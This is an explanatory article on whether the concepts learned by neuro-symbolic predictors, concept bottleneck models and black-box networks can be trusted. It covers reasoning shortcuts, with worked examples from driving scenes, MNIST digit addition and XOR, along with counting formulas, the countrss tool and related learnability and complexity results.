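# Can the concepts inside neural and neuro-symbolic models be trusted? What studies of reasoning shortcuts show

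## What is a concept-based model, and what would make its concepts trustworthy?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first identifies named, human-readable properties of the input, called *concepts*, and then uses them to predict a final answer, called the *label*. The concepts might include whether a lesion shows streaks or whether a street contains a pedestrian. An ordinary image classifier instead computes the label from the pixels without intermediate steps that a person can read.

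The case for building models this way comes from fields where someone is accountable for the decision. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that many black-box models detect melanoma accurately from magnified photographs of the skin, but clinicians hesitate to use them without a way to check how they reach their predictions. Suppose a model first predicted whether the lesion has dots or streaks, which clinicians already look for. A clinician could then check whether the streaks are really there, and whether they push the prediction in a medically sensible direction. These checks work only if "streaks" in the model means streaks on the skin. Researchers noticed as early as 2018 that a concept's meaning in a model can differ from its name, and since 2023 they have worked out much of the theory behind this mismatch.

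Their standard example is a car that must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present. The example is based on BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes that Xu, Yang and colleagues annotated with four driving actions and 21 categories of explanation in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The simplified version keeps three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and one label, stop or go.

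The model for this task has two parts. The *concept extractor*, a neural network, takes the dashcam image and returns a probability for each concept. The *inference layer* takes those probabilities and returns the label. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, the extractor gives 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The inference layer applies the rule K = (pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop), where ∨ means "or". If it treats the concepts as independent, it can add up the probabilities of the combinations that require a stop: red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and both together (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). The total is 0.92, so the car stops.

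The *ground-truth concept* is whether a pedestrian really is on the road, regardless of what the extractor predicts or whether anyone has recorded it. *Grounding* is the link between the name "pedestrian" inside the model and actual pedestrians.

### Three families of model

In *neuro-symbolic predictors*, a developer writes down in logic what people already know about the task, such as traffic law. This *prior knowledge*, K, connects concepts to labels, and in most systems only the concept extractor learns. DeepProbLog, probably the best known of these systems, performs the kind of sum shown above and gives probability zero to any label that contradicts K. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which turns the rule into a smooth function, so training can increase the degree to which it is satisfied. The Semantic Loss uses K only as a penalty during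 training, so prediction takes little computation, but the answers are not guaranteed to obey the rules. The training data normally pair each image only with its label and don't mark which images contain pedestrians, so the extractor has to learn from the stop and go labels alone.

*Concept bottleneck models* (CBMs) learn the inference layer too. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave them their name, but systems from 2009 already recognised faces and animals by predicting attributes first. End-to-end neural networks later overtook those systems on accuracy. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and added a training term that trains each neuron to match its annotated concept. Another learned layer, often linear, maps the concepts to the label.

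Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, their best bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an unrestricted network (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the unrestricted network. The models lost little accuracy by using a readable concept layer, which also made *intervention* possible. A radiologist who sees that the model's "bone spur" is an imaging artefact can correct that one value, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results if the predicted concepts did not align with the true ones.

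*Black-box networks* have no concept layer. An analyst looks for concepts after training, most often with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether pedestrians matter to a trained stop-or-go network, the analyst runs pictures of pedestrians and random pictures through it and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the vector for "pedestrian". For each image in the "stop" class, the analyst computes whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the network's score for "stop". The TCAV score is the share of stop images for which it would.

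The method needs no retraining, and sets of about 30 pictures have sufficed in some experiments. But as Kim and colleagues point out, any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. They therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times against fresh random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Even a concept that passes only describes the network, which does not compute its answer from that concept. A person therefore cannot correct the concept to change the answer, as the radiologist can with a bone spur.

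| Family | Where the step from concepts to label comes from | What the training data usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic predictor | Rules that a developer supplies | Labels |
| Concept bottleneck model | Training | Labels and at least some annotated concepts |
| Black-box network read with TCAV | There is no such step | Labels; the analyst brings concept examples later |

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats models in both of the first two families as a pair of functions, an extractor followed by an inference layer. Supplying prior knowledge fixes the inference layer in advance.

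### Why annotated concepts are scarce

*Concept supervision* means training on examples in which people have marked the ground-truth concepts as well as the label. It is expensive because a task with m concepts needs m times the annotation. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The next most popular dataset, also of animals, appeared in 22. Medical datasets are often small, and one collection of melanoma images with annotated skin patterns has 200 pictures.

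Concept annotations are less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests. A single crowd worker annotated each of the bird photographs. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of a species were marked as showing black wings, they marked all of them that way. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these species-wide marks with the original marks for each photograph. The two agreed in about 82% of cases, and in only about 84% when the comparison was limited to marks the workers were sure of, so careless annotation cannot be the main reason they differ. The species-wide marks often give a leg colour for a bird whose legs are not visible in the photograph.

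A model that recognises the species can therefore look up all its concepts and score 100% without examining the bird's legs. Koh and colleagues' models got about 97% of bird concepts right when scored against the species-wide labels. By Saralajew and colleagues' reasoning, a score that far above 82% shows that the model predicts what is typical of the species, including features the photograph does not show.

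Driving data have similar problems. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a BDD-OIA scene labeled with the explanation "traffic light is green" although no traffic light is visible. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), developers can now use models trained on paired images and text to build bottlenecks without human concept annotations, but Bortolotti and colleagues warn that concept annotations from such models may be unreliable.

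### Which benefits depend on grounding

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list four benefits of neuro-symbolic predictors. The predictors are as accurate as other deep networks on complex inputs, their answers comply with the rules, developers can reuse the learned concepts in other tasks, and people can read the explanations, tracing a decision back to the concepts behind it. Ordinary neural networks mainly offer accuracy, and the other three benefits are the reason for recommending neuro-symbolic models where errors have serious consequences.

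A model can predict the right labels and comply with its rules even when its concepts are wrongly grounded. For example, a car's "red light" concept might fire for both red lights and pedestrians, while its "pedestrian" concept never fires. The car still stops for every red light and every pedestrian, as the law requires, so its labels are perfect. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*: a wrong grounding of the concepts that still yields the right labels under the given rules. Compliance guarantees only that the label is consistent with the model's own concepts, not that those concepts match what is on the street.

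Reuse and readable explanations depend on grounding. If a concept extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights, a car that stops for a pedestrian will explain the stop by citing a red light that is not there. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows the danger of reusing such an extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The extractor reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the rule permits the ambulance to drive on. Formal verification has the same weakness. An engineer can prove that a vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof applies to whatever the "pedestrian" concept detects, which may not be pedestrians.

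Philosophers and cognitive scientists call a broader version of this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*, which Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would find symbols defined only by other symbols and never learn what any of them mean. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's worry that the meaning of a formal system's symbols is merely "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his proposed solution, which was to combine symbolic systems with neural networks.

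Neuro-symbolic predictors are combinations of that kind, and the car shows that connecting symbols to a camera is not enough, because a symbol can be connected to the wrong thing. The programmer who typed `pedestrian` into the rule meant pedestrians. In ordinary logic programming, the symbol would have that meaning because the programmer also defines when it is true. In the car, a trained network decides when it is true, and its training did not use the name `pedestrian`.

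### Three tests

What, then, would a trustworthy concept look like? The literature supports three tests, which ask different things of a model.

One condition for trusting a concept is that it matches its name. Marconato and colleagues defined this strictly in 2023, requiring the model's distribution over concepts to equal the true one for every possible input. The model must then give "pedestrian" its true probability. Models that learn their own rules without concept supervision need a looser definition, because their concepts have no names until a person assigns them. For these models, Bortolotti and colleagues require each learned concept to correspond to a single ground-truth concept, up to reordering and reversible relabelling. A neuron that is on exactly when there is no pedestrian would pass if the inference layer undoes the reversal, but a neuron that mixes pedestrians with red lights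 would fail.

Close agreement with annotations is a weaker requirement than either version, as the bird example shows. It can also hide a different fault, *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as unintended information in concept scores that the model exploits.

**The concept stays right when data or rules change.** A concept that matched the truth on every possible input would meet this condition automatically, even in a new setting such as an ambulance. In practice nobody checks every input. Developers measure concept accuracy on held-out examples, and Koh and colleagues note that if those examples are skewed, a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still score highly. So what matters in practice is whether the concept stays right *out of distribution*, on data, combinations of concepts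 or rules that differ from those in training. If the model has also learned its rules, they have to hold up too.

**The model's confidence in the concept is justified.** A model that grounds some concepts well and others badly can still be useful if its users know which are which. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the car. Both recognise green lights but confuse pedestrians with red lights. The first reports every concept with near certainty. The second gives green lights high probability but splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian" and "red light" when a person steps into the road. It fails the matching test just as badly as the first, but the user can see from its uncertainty which concepts to distrust.

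### The claim under examination

In 2024, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues introduced rsbench, a set of tasks and measurements for testing concepts in all three families of model, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They concluded that getting either neural networks or neuro-symbolic predictors to learn high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem".

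Most of these researchers work at the University of Trento, with colleagues at Pisa, Edinburgh and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler. Several of them also wrote the 2023 analysis, the work on confidence and the 2026 overview, so one group has produced much of the theory as well as the benchmark. Researchers outside this group, at NEC Labs Europe and the Politecnico di Torino, audited the bird data, and their audit covers only bottleneck models.

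The choice of tasks matters more than the overlap of authors. Bortolotti and colleagues filled rsbench with tasks that provably admit reasoning shortcuts. It is therefore useful for seeing how badly concepts can go wrong where shortcuts exist, but poorly suited to estimating how many real tasks have them. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real-world applications.

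## How can a model get every label right with the wrong concepts?

Training a neuro-symbolic predictor on labels alone checks its concepts only through the label that the rules derive from them. If several combinations of concepts give the same label, training cannot distinguish between them. The training objective of DeepProbLog and similar probabilistic systems shows why.

### The training objective

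A *concept vector* is one complete assignment of values to all the concepts, such as "pedestrian yes, red light no, green light no". For an input x, the concept extractor gives each concept vector c a probability p(c | x). The probability of a label y is the total probability of all the vectors for which the rules K allow that label:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c 1{(c, y) ⊨ K} · p(c | x)

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the vector and the label satisfy the rules, and 0 otherwise. If the rules allow several labels for the same vector, the system also rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1. Training adjusts the extractor to maximise the average logarithm of the correct label's probability over the training examples. The maximum is 0, and a model reaches it by giving every correct label probability 1, whatever its concepts are.

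In the car example, six of the eight possible vectors contain a pedestrian or a red light and so require a stop. The probability of "stop" is the sum of the probabilities of these six vectors, so an extractor that is certain of any one of them gives "stop" a probability of 1. If an image shows only a pedestrian, an extractor that is certain of "red light only" therefore predicts "stop" with the same probability as one that is certain of "pedestrian only".

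An even split between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" would also add up to a probability of 1 for "stop". Most systems cannot represent that split because they treat the concepts as independent given the image, which makes the sum easier to compute. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have an independent probability of 0.5, the chance that neither is present is 0.25, and "stop" gets only 0.75. The model can reach 1 only by becoming certain of at least one of the two concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) explains that, in general, independence makes the model commit to one of several interchangeable readings with no evidence for preferring it.

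### Sixty ways to read four digits

The usual small test case is adding handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The model sees two images, its concepts are the two digits, and the rule is ordinary addition. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview reduces the training set to two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The same network reads each image separately.

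The network has to assign a digit to each of the four shapes. Its readings of "4" and "5" must add up to 9, which is possible in ten ways, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. Its readings of "3" and "2" must add up to 5, which is possible in six ways. Neither choice restricts the other, so 10 × 6 = 60 mappings fit the training data perfectly. One is the intended mapping and the other 59 are reasoning shortcuts, including this one:

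| Image shows | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the model computes 3 + 6 = 9 for the first example and 1 + 4 = 5 for the second. It gets both sums right but misreads all four digits. The mistake becomes visible only on a new pair, such as a 4 and a 2, for which the model answers 7.

Another thousand pictures of a 4 next to a 5 would leave all 60 mappings in place, because they repeat an equation the model already satisfies. A new combination of digits adds a new equation. If the training set also contains "5 and 5 make 10", the network must read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4. Six mappings remain, because its readings of 3 and 2 can still vary. Adding "5 and 3 make 8" fixes the 3 and therefore the 2, which leaves only the intended mapping.

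Both additions are necessary. With "5 and 3 make 8" alone, six mappings remain possible, including one that maps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 1, 2 and 7. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In the original training set, no sum connects the pair 4 and 5 with the pair 3 and 2, so the readings of each pair can change without affecting the other. They also show that connecting all the digits does not guarantee a unique mapping, because sums that wrap around, as on a clock face, can let every reading shift together.

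### Two bits

In the digit example, the shortcuts disappear once the data contain the right combinations. But the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, has shortcuts even when the data contain every combination.

Suppose a single network takes an image of both bits and outputs a pair. It can map each of the four true pairs to any of four pairs, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The labels stay right only if it maps 00 and 11 each to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to 01 or 10. That leaves two options for each true pair, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings preserve every label, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

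One of the 15 wrong mappings sends both 00 and 11 to 00, and both 01 and 10 to 01. The first bit it outputs is always 0, and the second is the answer. The neural network has computed the exclusive-or directly from the pixels, and the rule that was supposed to do the reasoning only copies the second bit.

Suppose one reader handles each bit separately. It has only four options: read both bits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two always give two equal bits, so they get the label wrong whenever the true bits differ. Swapping always gets the label right, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so it is the only shortcut. More data can't remove it, since the training set already contains all four combinations.

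### Counting the shortcuts

Both examples left out the pixels and described only which concepts the extractor outputs for given true concepts. Researchers call this mapping the *concept remapping*, and it makes it possible to count shortcuts. For an extractor f, the remapping α sends a ground-truth concept vector g to α(g), the expected value of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g. A remapping is deterministic if it sends every g to a single concept vector with probability 1. A perfectly grounded model has the identity as its remapping, so α(g) = g for every g.

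In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved a theorem that counts the deterministic remappings that fit a task. The overview restates it with the intended one subtracted. If β is the function from concept vectors to labels that the rules define, then:

number of deterministic shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data} − 1

The sum counts every deterministic remapping that the network can learn and that gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data. The task has deterministic shortcuts whenever the result is above zero.

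The mappings that get every label right are easy to count if the data contain every combination and the network can learn any remapping. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) counts the concept vectors that lead to each label, raises each of these numbers to its own power, and multiplies the results. For the exclusive-or this gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, as before. For the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) it gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For the car, with six vectors that mean "stop" and two that mean "go", it gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624. Only one mapping in each total is the intended one. The total equals 1 only if each label follows from a single concept vector, and most tasks have far fewer labels than concept vectors. Restrictions on the network or gaps in the data make the count hard to do by hand, so researchers use software.

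The formula counts every mapping equally, so it shows which shortcuts are possible but not how often training ends in one. In the same 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues measured how often this happens on three-bit parity and on digit sums, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks from many random starting points until they had 30 models of each kind with near-perfect label likelihood. On parity, every model learned a shortcut. On digit sums, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with models that processed each bit or digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

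### Four causes

The formula has four parts that can raise or lower the count, and each corresponds to a choice that a developer makes.

**The rules** determine β. The overview compares two rules for the same pair of yes-or-no concepts, C₁ and C₂. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations gets its own label, and no shortcut exists. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share the label "yes", so 3³ = 27 mappings fit the labels and 26 of them are shortcuts. The car's rule for pedestrians and red lights is also an "or" rule. To reduce shortcuts, developers can sometimes tighten the rules, or train the model on several tasks that share concepts, which has the same effect as combining the tasks' rules.

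**The combinations in the data** determine how many conditions a mapping has to meet. Marconato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a version of digit addition that has only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in its training set, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The models read each digit separately, which had prevented every shortcut when the data were complete. With these 16 pairs, a model can exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get all the sums right. The Semantic Loss models scored 99.3% on labels and 0.2% on concepts, and the Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1% and 0.3%. (Both are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.)

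The loss, the quantity that training minimises, determines which mappings count as optimal. If it depends only on the labels, every mapping that gives the right labels is equally optimal. Suppose the developer adds a decoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the input images from the predicted concepts. A mapping that reads both 2 and 5 as 4 now has a higher loss, because the decoder has no way to determine which digit to draw. In the example with two sums, 24 of the 60 mappings give two different digits the same reading, so a perfect decoder rules them out. The other 36 remain, including the shortcut in the table. For three-bit parity, Marconato and colleagues calculate that adding a decoder reduces the number of mappings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576.

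The sum runs over only **the mappings the network can learn**. Reading each bit separately cuts the 16 label-preserving mappings for the exclusive-or to two. For some tasks, reading inputs separately removes all the shortcuts, and the overview describes a condition from Wang and colleagues that helps to identify those tasks. If one reader handles all the digits, it gives two equal digits the same reading, right or wrong. In addition, each pair of equal digits has a different sum (1 and 1 make 2, 2 and 2 make 4), so if the sum is right, the reading must be right too. The exclusive-or gives 0 for both 00 and 11, so swapped readings go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues proved that when the condition holds for pairs, the concept error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the label error.

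Their condition helps only if the data contain such pairs. That is why addition, which satisfies the condition, still had 59 shortcuts in the example with two sums, and why "5 and 5 make 10" was so informative.

### Why other architectures and more data do not help

Switching from DeepProbLog to another neuro-symbolic system cannot remove deterministic shortcuts. When the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector, any inference layer that respects the rules must return the label that ordinary logic assigns to that vector. Since β is the same for all these systems, so is the number of deterministic shortcuts.

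Marconato and colleagues check whether the three systems they tested share the same shortcuts. A deterministic shortcut for DeepProbLog sends every training image to a concept vector that implies the correct label. The same shortcut minimises the loss of Logic Tensor Networks, because their degrees of truth agree with ordinary logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1, so the rule is fully satisfied. The Semantic Loss penalises probability on concept vectors that contradict the correct label. The shortcut puts no probability on those vectors, so the penalty is zero.

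The systems can differ when the extractor spreads its probability over several combinations of concepts. In DeepProbLog's objective, any mixture of optimal mappings is also optimal, so two optimal deterministic mappings produce infinitely many others, although an extractor that treats concepts as independent cannot represent all of them. Logic Tensor Networks by default compute "a or b" as a + b − ab, where a and b are degrees of truth. An even mixture of "pedestrian only" and "red light only" gives each concept the value 0.5, which makes the rule "pedestrian or red light" true only to degree 0.75, so the mixture is a shortcut in DeepProbLog's objective but not for a Logic Tensor Network.

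More data cannot change the count either, unless they contain new combinations of concepts. The formula depends on which combinations occur, not how often. The overview proves that even with unlimited data, maximum likelihood does not determine the extractor if the rules map two different concept distributions to the same label distribution and the data include labels of that kind. Yang and colleagues, whose work the overview also reviews, used statistical learning theory to reach a similar conclusion. They proved that if a label in the data follows from more than one concept vector and the extractor can represent any function, some extractor has zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss.

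*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) treats the task as a puzzle of assigning a concept value to each cluster of similar inputs so that the values fit every training label. According to the overview, the concepts are learnable exactly when the puzzle has only one solution.

### When a count of zero is enough

The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, so a result of zero does not by itself rule out a model that gets its labels right by spreading probability over several concept vectors. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues found a condition on the inference layer, called *extremality*, under which a result of zero does rule out such models.

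An extractor can split its probability between two concept vectors that lead to different labels. The inference layer satisfies extremality if, for any such split, its most probable label has a lower probability than the most probable label for at least one of the vectors alone. In digit addition, the vectors (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the sums 1 and 2 with certainty. If the extractor splits its probability between them, neither sum reaches probability 1, so splitting between vectors with different sums always lowers the probability of the most probable sum.

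Under this condition, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended concepts. The proof idea is fairly simple for a system like DeepProbLog. A model with perfect label likelihood cannot put any probability on a concept vector that leads to a wrong label. If we pick one vector with nonzero probability for each true combination of concepts, our choices form a deterministic mapping that gets every label right. Since the task has no deterministic shortcuts, that mapping must be the identity, whichever vectors we pick. So the model puts all its probability on the true concepts.

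In the February 2025 preprint, the condition requires the label probability for a split to be "no larger" than for the better of the two vectors, while the formula in the 2026 overview requires it to be strictly smaller. The proof needs the strict version. An inference layer that returned the label of the more probable vector would satisfy the looser version, but it would give the correct label probability 1 even if the extractor put only 60% on the right concepts and the other 40% on concepts with a different label.

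DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy extremality, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable versions of "and" and "or". Concept bottleneck models do not always satisfy it, but Bortolotti and colleagues show that several popular architectures do.

### Where the assumptions fail

The counting formula and the theorem rest on three assumptions about the data.

All the theory assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, and that the rules are correct. The first assumption fails when a driver stops for a police officer, because none of the car's three concepts accounts for the "stop" label. The model must then either predict a pedestrian or a red light that is not there, or get the label wrong.

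The count and the theorem also assume that each input fully determines its concepts. This holds for clearly written digits. It fails for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because the same image could come from a street with or without a pedestrian. It also fails for the driving scene whose annotation cites a green light that the camera did not capture. In such cases the true remapping is no longer the identity, so the formula compares models with the wrong standard. The proof that labels cannot determine the concepts does not depend on this assumption, so shortcuts remain possible in these cases, but a count of zero no longer guarantees that a model avoids them.

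The last assumption is that each concept vector has exactly one label. Traffic law often allows more than one action. Suppose that at a junction a car may go straight on or turn left, and that half the drivers in the data do each. A model could split its probability evenly between two wrong concept vectors, "this lane is for going straight" and "this lane is for turning left", and match the drivers' behaviour perfectly. Neither vector would match it alone, so this shortcut is not included in the count of deterministic shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues prove that such shortcuts can exist when the assumption fails, and that eliminating the deterministic ones does not remove them.

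## Can anyone tell in advance whether the concepts will come out right?

A developer knows everything in the counting formula before training starts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data and the kind of network. The developer should therefore be able to find out in advance which wrong groundings a task allows, and to change the rules or collect other data if it allows too many. This is difficult because the number of possible mappings grows very quickly with the number of concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts have 8 concept vectors and 8⁸ mappings between them, about 17 million. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, the number of mappings has more than 13 million digits.

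### Counting with a logic solver

The rsbench suite includes a tool, countrss, that counts the acceptable mappings without going through them one at a time. Bortolotti and colleagues represent a mapping as a grid of on-or-off cells, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted value. If the car's model reads red lights as pedestrians, the cell in row "red light" and column "pedestrian" is on. The tool then writes the conditions for an acceptable mapping as one logical formula over the cells. Every true value must lead to exactly one predicted value, and for every combination of concepts in the training data, the rules must derive the correct label from the predicted values.

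Each way of filling in the grid that makes the formula true is a mapping that fits the data, so countrss only has to count the formula's solutions, and good software exists for that. It counts them exactly for small tasks. For larger ones, it uses an approximate counter, whose estimate is within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

Marconato and colleagues give two example grids for the car. One swaps red lights and pedestrians, and it satisfies the formula because "pedestrian or red light" stays equally true after the swap. The other reads red lights correctly but never reports a pedestrian, and it fails the formula because the car would drive on whenever a pedestrian was the only reason to stop.

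Bortolotti and colleagues tried countrss on two tasks with three bits each: AND, where the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR, where the label is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. With all eight combinations of bits in the training data, the tool found 6 mappings for AND and 24 for XOR. With a single training example, it found 192 for XOR. For AND, it found 48 if the example's label was 1, and 336 if the label was 0.

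These figures can be rebuilt by hand. They all fit one of the restrictions that countrss offers, which pairs each predicted bit with a different true bit. With three bits, there are six such pairings. Each predicted bit can then copy its partner, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1. That makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 candidates before any are ruled out using the training examples.

For a single example, two of the four functions return 1 and two return 0, whatever the true bit is. Each of the eight possible predicted vectors therefore comes from eight of the 64 choices of functions. Four of those vectors give the right XOR label, which leaves 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 candidates. If the AND label is 1, only the vector 111 gives it, which leaves 8 × 6 = 48. If the AND label is 0, the other seven vectors all give it, which leaves 7 × 8 × 6 = 336.

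With all eight combinations in the data, the two constant functions always fail, because every bit affects the label in some combination. Flipping fails for AND because 111 has to stay 111, so only copying works, in any of the six pairings. For XOR, flipping two bits leaves the label unchanged, so the model can flip either no bits or any two of the three. That gives four options for each of the six pairings, or 24 in total.

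These totals include the intended mapping, so the numbers of shortcuts are 5 and 23, although Bortolotti and colleagues use that term for the totals. All five shortcuts for AND read every bit correctly but put bits in the wrong positions.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is the more ambiguous of the two tasks. That depends on the network, as the number of mappings that fit all eight examples shows:

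| What the network can learn | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Any mapping from three bits to three bits | 823,543 | 65,536 |
| A separate function for each bit, with the bits in any order (countrss) | 6 | 24 |
| A separate function for each bit, with the bits in their own order | 1 | 4 |
| One function for all three bits, with the bits in their own order | 1 | 1 |

A network that sees all three bits at once has more ways to go wrong on AND, because seven of the eight vectors lead to the label 0 and it can confuse them freely (7⁷ = 823,543 possible mappings). Marconato and colleagues note that countrss has to assume that the network processes each concept separately, because otherwise the formula would have orders of magnitude more variables than current solvers can handle. A low count is therefore only weak evidence that a network extracting all its concepts from a single street image will learn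 them correctly. The 2024 version of the tool also doesn't cover BDD-OIA, the only task in rsbench made from real driving photographs.

### From label error to concept error

The counts cover models that get every label right. Real models make mistakes, so a developer also needs to know how large the concept error can be when the label error is small. The theorems on this question seem to contradict one another, mainly because they assume different kinds of networks.

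Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that a network that can represent any function can have zero label loss and unlimited concept loss whenever the *knowledge complexity* of the rules is below its maximum. Knowledge complexity is the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for each label, averaged over the data. In the car example, "stop" excludes two of the eight vectors and "go" excludes six, so if the two labels are equally common, the complexity is 4. The maximum is 7, one less than the number of vectors, and the rules reach it only if every label in the data is compatible with exactly one vector. The concept loss can be unlimited because it is logarithmic, and therefore infinite for a model that is certain of a wrong concept, but the share of concepts that a model gets wrong can't exceed 100%.

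Most tasks have less than the maximum knowledge complexity, including some that networks learn well. When all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, addition has a knowledge complexity of 93.3 out of a possible 99. The theorem therefore applies to addition, but in the 2023 experiments none of the models that read each digit separately learned a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that kind of network, one that reads each of k inputs separately and in the same way. The general form of their condition on the rules, *k-unambiguity*, requires that k copies of one concept value never give the same label as k copies of another. For small label errors, the concept error is then at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error, which generalizes the square-root bound for pairs.

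To see where the root comes from, suppose a network misreads one in ten pictures of a 3, always as an 8. If the two pictures in each example are independent, it misreads both in only one in a hundred pairs of 3s, and the condition guarantees a wrong label only for those pairs. A label error of 1% can therefore go with a concept error of around 10% for two inputs and around 32% for four, ignoring the constant. The data needed also grows quickly with k. Halving the concept error takes roughly four times as many examples with two inputs and sixteen times as many with four.

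Under this condition, whether XOR is safe depends on the number of bits. With three bits, all 0s give the label 0 and all 1s give the label 1, which is why the last row of the table has a 1 for XOR. With two or four bits, all 0s and all 1s both give 0, so the network can swap the two digits.

He and Li, in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that k copies of the same value are often not a valid input. In the car example, the three concepts are different kinds of thing in a single image, so "three copies of one value" has no meaning. Marconato and colleagues list extending the bound to other kinds of network as an open problem.

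He and Li judge whether concepts are learnable by solving a puzzle with one unknown for each cluster of similar inputs. They therefore assume that the network already groups its inputs by concept, so that two images get the same prediction if and only if they show the same thing. If the puzzle has several solutions, the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most d/L, where L is the number of concept values and d is the number on which the solutions disagree. If it has only one solution, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the concept error the developer will accept. Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, the number of examples grows roughly as 1/εᵏ.

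The faster rate depends on the strong assumption that the network keeps different concepts in separate groups. He and Li point out that pretraining and self-supervised learning encourage networks to form such groups. But a car whose "red light" concept fires for red lights and pedestrians alike has put both in one group, so their theorem does not apply to it, however much data it is trained on.

### Is there only one solution?

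A solver can check whether such a puzzle has only one solution, meaning that the task has no shortcuts, but Takemura and colleagues proved that this check is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed shortcut satisfies the rules, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. Their proof converts any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one with the formula's solutions. A fast general test for shortcuts would therefore also quickly determine whether any formula has a solution, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The same construction shows that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Finding the smallest set of extra facts that removes every shortcut is NP-hard.

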